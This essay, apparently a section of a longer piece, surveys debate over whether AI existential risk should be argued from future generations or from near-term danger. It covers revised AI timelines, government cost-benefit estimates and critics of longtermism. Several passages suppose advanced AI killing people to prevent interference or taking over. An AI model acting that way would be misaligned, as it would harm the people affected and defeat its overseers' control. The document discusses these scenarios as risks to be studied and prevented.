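In her 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how soon companies would have that much. By the time Yglesias wrote about the report in 2022, she had moved her median date for such a system from 2050 to 2040.

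Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. In 2026, Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most of Cotra's method had held up and that the largest error was in one input. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was closer to 200%. She had warned that she had researched this part least, and she had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

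Small errors in a growth rate compound quickly. Cotra's approach implied that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently researchers use it) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, it would grow by a factor of about 140,000 at the higher rate, instead of 600. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model in 2025, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

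AI systems also improved quickly. The evaluator METR rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that, by this measure, AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were close to tasks that take a day.

Forecasters who expected fast AI progress mostly still underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, and not by much.

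In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They then thought that year the most likely, although their median dates were later. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

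That last revision deserves some caution. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given AI only a 50% chance of replacing human researchers before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but METR would not have been surprised by a multiple anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasts also come from a small circle. Alexander and Lifland both helped write *AI 2027*, so their agreement with its other authors isn't independent evidence.

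Alexander's own dates are later. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, also from 2026, he gave AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He left the remaining 25% for later dates partly because some people he respects expect much slower progress. He also thought it would probably take about another ten years before AI was so powerful that humans could no longer stop it from killing them.

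These changes probably explain much of the move from the longtermist reason to the near-term one. People had cited astronomical numbers of future lives as a reason to work on AI since Bostrom's 2003 paper, when few expected the danger within their own lifetimes. Cotra's original forecast put the danger within the lifetime of a 23-year-old, and later forecasts put it within the lifetimes of much older people. Someone who was 60 in 2022 would be 90 on Cotra's original median date and 72 on Alexander's.

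Earlier dates support only the first premise, though. On the second, Alexander estimated a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity, given how much companies currently do about safety, and he called himself more optimistic than most people who think about AI safety. The third premise may even have become harder to defend, because researchers who expect such systems in 2027 have very little time left to make them safe.

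### Recent versions

Introductions to AI risk now often leave out future generations. In a 2023 Time article quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, predicted that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares made the same claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The prediction is about whoever is alive at the time, so a reader who is indifferent to people not yet born has as much reason as anyone else to care whether it is true.

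Linchuan Zhang's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) makes its argument without appealing to future generations. Zhang argues that companies are building AI that will surpass people at almost every economically and militarily important task, and that many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world. Zhang also argues that developers can't specify the systems' goals or check what they will do, and concludes that the systems might kill people to prevent interference or as a side effect of some other plan.

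Zhang's version has even less philosophy in it than Nanda's post from four years earlier. Nanda explained why a 1% chance of extinction should matter to people with ordinary moral views, while Zhang gives no probability of extinction and assumes that readers don't want to die. Zhang also commits less to a date. Superhuman AI might take 3 years or 30, either of which most readers would live to see, and Zhang thinks the uncertainty, if anything, makes the case more urgent.

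## The argument from ordinary government cost-benefit analysis

When a US agency considers a rule on road safety or air pollution, it estimates how many lives the rule would save, puts a dollar value on them and compares the total with the cost. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this method is enough to justify work on existential risk. US agencies were already willing to spend up to $4 million to save one citizen, which puts the value of all American lives at about $1.3 quadrillion. One reader of Nanda's post, which appeared a few months later, saw it as building on this interview.

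Shulman then worked out the argument in detail with Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They posted a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023, and it became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They argue that governments, by their own existing standards, should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, and that longtermism should have only a limited role in policy.

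### Why longtermism asks too much of a government

The best-known longtermist argument assumes that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many people reject that assumption. Shulman and Thornley add that the argument "overshoots" because it supports not only more spending to prevent catastrophes, but also extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

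Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives shows how this happens. It is the value he gives to lowering the probability of extinction by one in 100 million. At $7 million a life, which is low by US standards, a project that achieved this would be worth $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists never to make a calculation for a government that counts future lives as benefits and values them at a price per life that agencies designed for living citizens.

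They also describe what a government that accepted the premise might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that posed even a very small existential risk. It could build colonies deep underground, permanently cut off from everyone else, and train the residents to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on things like Social Security, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of new cures for diseases.

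Most voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They also think it would be wrong for a government to try.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley count only disasters that kill at least five billion people. For the risk over the next century they mostly borrow Ord's estimates: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

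1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly over ten decades, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. A disaster that kills five billion of at most nine billion people kills at least five in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The AI figure may be too high for this purpose because, like Carlsmith's, it includes takeovers that leave most people alive. The pandemic figure is probably too low because it leaves out plagues that kill billions but that humanity recovers from.

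They then estimate the cost of a package of measures for the coming decade. The Biden administration's plans for pandemic preparedness come to about $176 billion. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, adds about $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk and another $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

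To price the lives a project would save, government cost-benefit analyses use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million and could expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. US agencies mostly infer the figure from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, and its figure for 2025 is $14.2 million. Charities working abroad can save a life for a few thousand dollars, so a project whose benefits exceed its costs by this measure may still be a poor choice for a donor.

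Shulman and Thornley take the bottom of the range. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million Americans, that saves

0.055% × 330 million ≈ 181,500 lives,

which are worth

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion.

Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley use 7% a year, the highest rate that US guidance recommends, and suppose that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later:

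$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. They estimate that 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. That share is worth $517 billion, so the package is worth more than it costs even if the government gives no weight to foreigners or to anyone born later.

Under another common standard, the government pays $100,000 for each year of healthy life. The benefit then falls to $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that analysts of medical spending often cite, the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still pass, and they regard that threshold as out of date.

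### What the ratio depends on

The calculation of benefits doesn't use the 17% or the 1.85%. They only make a cut of 0.1 points plausible, since it would mean preventing about one in 18 of the catastrophes expected in the decade. The ratio depends directly on the size of the cut, as the table shows. The middle column keeps the cautious values above, and the last uses $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

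| Cut in the decade's risk (percentage points) | Benefit ÷ cost, cautious values | Benefit ÷ cost, less cautious values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points the better estimate, so they believe the true ratio is well above 1.6. But their support for even 0.1 points is weak. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that match what we know about ours, and say that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the estimate means but doesn't give much reason to believe it. The estimate of the package's effect could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas valuing a life at $14 million instead of $7 million only doubles the ratio.

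The case for pandemic measures can rest on past events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. If the measures cut the yearly risk of another one from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost. Nobody can make the same argument for AI, because there has never been an AI catastrophe.

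The AI measures, however, make up only about 3% of the package's cost, while AI accounts for more than half of the risk. On the cautious values, spending $10 billion on them is worthwhile if it lowers the decade's risk by about one in 65,000. Ord's 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so the spending would need to prevent only about one in 700 of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years, and agrees with Ord about how dangerous it would be, should put the decade's risk well above 1%, so preventing an even smaller share would be enough. This won't persuade a sceptic who thinks that AI safety research achieves nothing, but the case for the AI measures can withstand larger errors in the estimates than the case for the whole package.

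### A small role for future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments haven't already paid for these measures, despite their good value, because hardly anyone has an interest in campaigning for them. A safer world is in most people's interest, they say, but a campaigner bears a large share of the costs and gets a tiny share of the benefit. They want longtermists to do the campaigning. People motivated by the far future would then be asking the government to act for the sake of its present citizens.

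Shulman and Thornley conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy built on strong longtermism. They argue that the best measures against extinction, including AI safety research, save present lives cheaply enough to pass a cost-benefit test, and that further spending achieves less and less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point of that risk. If better detection had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a point. These numbers are invented, so they don't measure how quickly the returns to real spending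 fall.

Some measures would help the far future much more than they would help people alive now. The main example is a refuge, which is a large, well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save only a small fraction of the present population, so it looks like poor value by the calculation above.

Shulman and Thornley would pay for refuges out of what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments rather than to protect themselves. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein had already argued that agencies should count it, and there are precedents. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to let wheelchair users in, and noted that even pennies each would justify the cost. If Americans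 were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend

$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year,

which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

Longtermists may try to raise that $5 by persuading people in public. But Shulman and Thornley say they should not press the government, even privately, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay, including after it has funded everything that passes the cost-benefit test. One reason is respect for other people's preferences. Another is that voters who suspect longtermists of wanting to sacrifice the present generation will try to keep them out of power, which will block measures that would have benefited everyone.

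### Ord's objections

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* uses risk estimates from Ord, who raised several objections in the forum discussion of the paper. He was sympathetic to the project but doubted that the calculation would get governments to spend enough. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and, he thought, values a life at about a fifth as much, so the same package would be worth only about 1/25 as much to Britain. He added that even in the United States, a package with an average benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 could include some measures that are excellent value and others that cost more than they are worth, and a government should fund only the good ones.

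Martin and Pindyck (2015) found a related problem with applying a cost-benefit test to each catastrophe separately. A society that faces several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one, considered alone, exceeds its cost.

Thornley replied that the main calculation was deliberately cautious, and he added the higher ratios to the paper partly in response. He also suggested that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and Thornley cited the success of the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as one reason for optimism. Ord's point about Britain largely holds at the higher ratios, since even 20 divided by 25 is less than 1. However, a small country would not need to buy the whole package.

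Ord also denied that longtermism has to overshoot. Many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without adding up future lives. For example, someone might see humanity as a partnership that stretches back 10,000 generations and feel a duty not to be the generation that breaks it. People can also believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still limit the sacrifices a government may demand. Similarly, people who think foreigners matter equally don't usually want their government to spend its whole budget on them. In *The Precipice*, Ord had suggested 1% of the world's output as a possible long-term target for spending on existential risks.

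Thornley agreed that these views need not overshoot, and said the paper was aimed at the best-known argument, which is based on the enormous number of future lives. His remaining objection was that the other views don't give a government a threshold for how much a measure must reduce the risk, per $1 billion, to deserve funding. Cost-benefit analysis does, which is useful to an official with a list of proposals, though the official still has to guess whether each proposal meets the threshold.

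Ord's last worry was that cost-benefit analysis has little sway with voters or politicians, and bores or even repels many people, though it may influence civil servants who have to apply it. Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a criterion for which measures governments should fund, and that advocates could use other reasons, including longtermist ones, to get them funded. Ord thought this left them "not too far apart". Under Thornley's distinction, someone can accept the whole calculation and still talk to voters about future generations, as Ord thought advocates sometimes should.

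## The argument for keeping future generations in the pitch

MacAskill made the fullest case for talking to the public about future generations in a reply to Alexander, posted under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* in about August 2022, while he was promoting *What We Owe the Future*. He wrote that the question kept him up at night. He wanted effective altruists to promote both longtermism and the idea of existential risk and see which caught on, but he leaned towards longtermism.

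He meant weak longtermism, whereas Alexander had quoted a 2020 definition close to strong longtermism. Part of Alexander's complaint then loses its force, because a listener can accept weak longtermism without giving someone in the year 30,000 the same weight as themselves.

MacAskill also doubted that existential risk was easier to pitch than longtermism. Most people working on existential risk, including him, thought the large majority of it came from AI, so in practice "holy shit, x-risk" meant "holy shit, AI risk". He had found that a lot of people hated that idea and saw it as a tech bro's worry or a doomsday cult. He cited message tests in which the educated public liked longtermism and existential risk about equally. He also warned that small changes of wording can matter a great deal. For example, "We care about the unborn" means nearly the same as "We care about future generations"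 but would get a very different reception.

### Goals and means

His main argument would hold even if the two pitches were equally popular. He thought a movement should promote its goals, because the best means of reaching them can change. For a longtermist, preventing an AI catastrophe is a means to a good long-run future. If a war breaks out, or transformative AI turns out to be much further off than expected, a longtermist will look for another way to improve that future, while someone who joined only to avoid being killed by AI has no reason to do so.

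He gave two examples of campaigns that promoted a means rather than an end. People who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is probably worse for animals because each chicken provides so little meat. The 1970s campaigns against nuclear power left environmentalists hating one of the best clean technologies.

MacAskill also wanted people to promote whichever of their beliefs they were least likely to abandon in the next ten years. For him that was weak longtermism, but he accepted that others might be surer that transformative AI is a very big deal and that society isn't thinking about it enough. This was a large concession to Nanda's position. Nanda was sceptical of the moral theory and convinced of the danger, so by MacAskill's rule he was right to lead with the danger.

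### Three predictions

MacAskill named three ways in which recruiting people with "holy shit, x-risk" could go wrong.

1. The movement would neglect futures that are bad without extinction, above all those in which people control AI but use it to lock in poor values. MacAskill thought that a large share of the future's expected value would be lost this way.
2. Some converts would come to favour faster AI. If people who don't care about future generations learn how powerful AI could be, they may notice what it could do for them, up to "a digital immortality of bliss". If they also think the risk of misalignment is small by comparison, they will want AI sooner. MacAskill said that this was already a common view in Silicon Valley, and Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing reasons in a similar way about people already alive.
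3. The movement would lose credibility if the danger receded. Suppose AI progress slowed for ten years. People who had joined out of fear would drift off to other things, and those who had raised the alarm would get a bad reputation.

The third prediction has not been tested, because forecasts have since moved earlier. It could still come true if very capable AI arrived and did no great harm. All three predictions depend on how people who joined out of fear would later behave, and MacAskill offered no evidence about that. Nanda's impression was that very few people accept the arguments about AI but choose to work on something more pressing because they don't care about future people.

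### Giving the real reason

Alexander had already agreed that philosophers with longtermist motives should say so, but Lifland went further. He had estimated that if only living people count, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as the best alternatives, with a lot of uncertainty either way. It therefore seemed somewhat dishonest to him to tell recruits that they could ignore future generations and reach the same conclusion. He minded most about people who might spend their careers on the problem, less about donors, and least about policymakers.

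In his answer, Alexander said that what longtermism he had came down to a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that including this would make the pitch more honest, and that Alexander's original post had left it out. It would add only a sentence or so, and a listener could agree with it without hearing about total utilitarianism.

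The argument from honesty applies only to people whose priorities depend on future generations. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, Nanda wrote that his moral disagreements with other effective altruists made basically no important difference to what he did, so he could leave future generations out without misleading anyone. A donor who chooses AI safety over malaria nets because of 10¹⁶ possible lives would mislead people by leaving those lives out.

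One reader objected to MacAskill calling longtermism and existential risk "memes". To this reader, it sounded as if the plan was to get people to believe something by using whatever wording spread best. The reader thought the aim should be to convince those who want to understand it.

### Morale

A psychology professor who replied to Alexander agreed that existential risk grabs outsiders' attention better. He worried more about people who already took the danger seriously, because they can burn out or become fatalistic. He thought they needed a picture of a future worth having to stay cheerful, especially when the news is bad and they start to wonder what about humanity is worth saving.

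The professor also guessed that much of the public would respond better to hope than to alarm. He suggested that devout Christians, who already take a very long view of their own souls, might like the idea of a future with many more souls to save. A reader who had grown up in the church didn't think this would make sense to Christians, and another said that they are drawn instead to stewardship, the wise use of what God has given them.

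The professor warned that many religious and conservative people would not think a future of post-humans and machines worth saving, and that the public will fight for the long-term future only if it looks familiar. But the largest estimates of how many people could live depend on digital minds and the settlement of other stars. A speaker who wants to inspire a general audience may have to leave out the possibilities that tilt the longtermist calculation so heavily toward future generations.

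The professor called his view a hunch and said somebody should test it. Nanda's account of his day-to-day motivation suggests that some people working on AI risk don't rely much on either fear or hope.

### Opening with the risk

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, proposed a compromise in August 2022. He thought advocates should normally open with the possibility of an existential catastrophe soon, because that message is the most important and people are more likely to welcome it. A few steps later, they should add future generations as a further reason to prioritise the problem. He also wanted people to keep promoting longtermism separately. Todd thought that making existential risk the top priority probably does require caring a good deal about future people, perhaps valuing all future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, but that it doesn't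 require strong longtermism.

The compromise addresses most of Lifland's worry if listeners stay for the later steps. It also fits Nanda's reply to MacAskill fairly well. Nanda was happier with weak longtermism than with strong, but pointed out that recruits would still have to be persuaded about AI, which he accepted was the harder task.

Nanda wanted work on AI risk to be "a broad tent" that people could join without first settling a contested question in moral philosophy. He feared that people who already believed AI was dangerous would hear about 10³⁰ future people, conclude that the field was for a certain kind of philosopher, and stay away.

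He did allow that longtermism might work as a gateway, if people who came for the philosophy met AI safety researchers and changed their minds about AI. His claim was also only about recruiting people for careers, not about changing society's values. But he wasn't sure that spreading concern for the future would have time to matter, with less than 20 years to go before advanced AI. He asked MacAskill whether the idea was that better values in society would lead to better values in the AI.

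### Survival or a better future

Toby Tremlett, who organised debates on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) that "longtermism" came up far less often there than it used to, partly for Alexander's reasons. He thought that a movement whose priorities amount to preventing extinction may as well say so, but that nobody then discusses projects that would improve the future without reducing the risk of extinction. In March he asked users whether, at the margin, it was better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures in which we survive.

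"We" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, so if AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that might not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page that most AI safety work therefore fell on the "better futures" side, the reverse of how people had usually presented it. The votes are a poor guide to how much users cared about preventing an AI takeover, both because of this definition and because at least one voter ignored it.

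The reasons users gave in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) are more informative. Several who favoured preventing extinction said that improving the future might well matter more, but that they couldn't see how to do it. Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future at all, because visions he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. On the other side, the researcher Michael St Jules saw no value in creating future people for their own sake, but he wanted their lives to go well if they were going to exist. He reasoned that extinction would kill only billions, while far more people than that could live badly if humanity survived.

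Tremlett also hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). There MacAskill agreed that preventing extinction would attract a broader coalition than trying to improve the far future. He took this as a reason for longtermists to work on improving the far future, because other people would neglect it. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen objected that extinction is permanent, while changes to a society's values may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought such a lock-in, for instance through institutions that AI systems enforce, was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

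One forum user, jackva, thought the week should not have happened. He argued that few projects fall clearly on one side of the question, and that debating it in public repeated "the communicative mistakes of 2022" by alienating possible allies for little practical gain.

MacAskill went ahead anyway. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays he published that August, divides the value of the future into the chance of surviving this century, *S*, and the value of the future if we survive, *F*, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. "Surviving" here means avoiding a future of almost no value, so a takeover by AI systems whose civilisation is worth nothing counts as a failure to survive even if people live through it. He illustrates the model with *S* = 80% and *F* = 10%, which are close to his own views. Making survival certain would then gain

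(1 − *S*) × *F* = 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain

*S* × (1 − *F*) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%,

or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to just 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival.

The 10% is measured against a very high standard. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill notes that medieval peasants would probably have seen today's rich countries as a land of plenty, and that what we would now call utopia might fall just as far short of what is possible. He also says the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. If the chance of survival were 10% and *F* stayed at 10%, the two gains would be equal, at 9% each.

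The series supports the first of his 2022 predictions with numbers. If the numbers are roughly right, a movement that talks only about death overlooks most of what is at stake. MacAskill expects other people to do much of the work on survival, since hardly anyone wants to die, and thinks the risk would stay high only if there were a major failure of rationality. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such failures are normal, and asked whether it was surprising that people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing. MacAskill considers tractability the weakest part of the case. He claims only that improving the future is comparable in importance to surviving, and that people should find out whether they can do anything about it.

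The forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* accepts that work on better futures probably does need longtermism to motivate it, but agrees with Nanda that most other high-priority work doesn't. Even for better futures, its author would like people to stop debating whether longtermism is true and ask which particular actions would have lasting, predictable effects. Thornley disagreed about existential risk, because on his and Shulman's more optimistic figures, malaria prevention still saves about twice as many living people as existential risk work for the same money.

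Another reply defended longtermism on its record. Its writer found it hard to explain Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety and biosecurity without longtermist writing, and believed that such writing had significantly influenced most leading technical researchers in AI safety. The post's author agreed that it had motivated many people, but put the chance that it had also driven away capable, less philosophical people at between 10% and 40%. The record can't settle this because it leaves out people who heard the pitch and went elsewhere.

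A third commenter expected longtermism to matter more with time. Governments and other institutions that care mainly about the present still have cheap ways to reduce existential risk, and for now longtermists can help with those. Once those are used up, perhaps within a few decades, longtermists will have to move on to projects that only they care about, such as making sure the future is large or that nobody spreads wild animal suffering to other planets. The author found this reasonable and said she had meant only that longtermism wasn't necessary for work on existential risk, not that it was irrelevant.

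## Critics who reject longtermism and distrust talk of extinction

MacAskill, Alexander and Nanda disagreed about how to talk about AI risk, but all three wanted more people to work on it. Other writers think longtermism is harmful, and several also doubt that AI could kill everyone. These critics tend to suspect that advocates who stop mentioning future generations have changed only their wording.

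### Harm to people alive now

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) that enormous future populations make almost any present suffering look small. Torres imagined Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, Greaves and MacAskill's view values both buttons equally, and Torres wrote that they would have to flip a coin to choose.

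Torres's main example was climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds existential risk research, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without runaway warming. A longtermist may therefore give it low priority even if it displaces millions of people, because humanity would recover. Torres also feared that a political leader who took the numbers literally could use them to excuse atrocities. Torres agreed that people matter equally whenever they live, but denied that creating new people is as good as saving existing people.

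Longtermists accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but left out the opening words, which limited the claim to standard utilitarians, and Bostrom isn't one. Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation as "a small misstep for mankind", but not the next sentence, where Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Torres also cited a worry about atrocities from Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar who generally supports longtermism and resented the way Torres used his remark.

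These complaints are fair, and they weaken Torres's account of what longtermists want, but they don't change the arithmetic. Shulman and Thornley, who are far more sympathetic to longtermism, also concluded that a government acting on it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim about what people ought to do to cases where doing it would violate no serious rights. That limit should rule out atrocities, but it would still let a donor neglect malaria.

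### Institutions left as they are

The philosopher Alice Crary's objection in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) doesn't depend on how large the future is. Effective altruists, and longtermists after them, try to judge actions impartially, by how much wellbeing they produce anywhere and at any time. Crary argues that nobody can understand an injustice such as racism this way, because it persists through particular institutions with their own histories. She concludes that people who reason this way will overlook the movements that fight such injustices and look for solutions that existing institutions can deliver.

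Crary finds this pattern in what Ord and MacAskill write about climate change. They discuss clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, but say little about deeper social change. MacAskill writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary calls this empty rhetoric because his remedy is to donate to effective charities. She thinks longtermism appeals to the very rich because it lets them see themselves as saviours without asking how they made their money. Their foundations then shape public life with little public control, helped by tax exemptions that cost the public large sums.

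Some effective altruists reply that nothing in their method prevents them from assessing social movements too. Crary answers that the method itself hides the injustice. She also rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's proposal to put less emphasis on extinction and return to fighting poverty, because he would keep the same method.

The near-term catastrophe argument doesn't need that method. A union organiser who had never heard of utilitarianism could believe that AI might kill the union's members and want to shut down the companies building it, which would change existing economic arrangements. But Crary's objection still applies to some people who make the near-term argument. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis is the kind of calculation she distrusts, and a safety organisation that depends on a billionaire's foundation has the same accountability problem whether it justifies its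 work by longtermism or by near-term catastrophe.

### One family of ideas

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members of these overlapping movements variously hope to enhance human beings with technology, settle space, or create minds far more capable than ours. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most mental work) come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers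 can develop safety protocols for those.

In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres added that the same ideas also inspire the people who want to stop AGI. OpenAI's history gives this some support. Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) quotes Sam Altman as writing in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This is a problem for anyone who warns about AI, including people who never mention future generations, because some listeners may decide to build it first. The link to eugenics matters less, since an idea's origins are poor evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

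Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the acronym helps outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs it covers as holding them all. Brennan notes that Republicans and Democrats share assumptions a medieval peasant would find striking, such as the belief that citizens should elect their leaders, yet nobody concludes that they have the same ideology. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

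Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years. Brennan also argues that longtermism makes climate change more important, because Ord estimates a one in 1,000 chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe. That only partly answers Torres, whose complaint was about the harm climate change will do if humanity survives it.

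### Objections to the near-term argument

Torres rejects the near-term argument on factual grounds but holds a moral view very close to the one behind it. In the 2025 article, Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On this view, extinction need not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children, but AI killing everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill more people.

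Torres warned in a 2022 Washington Post article that a superintelligence might wipe us out, as Tangermann reported in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*. Torres wanted researchers to slow down or pause, and governments to force them to if they refused. By 2023 Torres had changed their mind, mainly because nobody had given a plausible account of how AI could kill everyone. Bostrom had suggested mosquito-like robots from hidden nanofactories, and Yudkowsky had suggested microscopic machines that lie dormant in people's blood. In Truthdig, Torres called it vacuous to answer that a superintelligence would find some method beyond our understanding, because then anything might happen, including our survival.

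The demand for a mechanism is reasonable, but it sets a high standard. A chess player can be sure of losing to a computer without knowing which moves it will play. But chess has fixed rules, and it is much less clear how far intelligence alone would get an AI system against eight billion people. Torres also compared appeals to expected value with a mugger who threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over $5. Like the worry about fanaticism, this comparison has little force against people who put the chance of extinction at 1% or more.

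Other critics have said that the technology is too far away to worry about. In August 2022 David Karpf, who studies political communication, wrote that AGI was nowhere close and might never exist. He also wrote that success at chess or at writing convincing text had no bearing on general intelligence. This version of the objection is much less convincing now because AI has improved so quickly since then.

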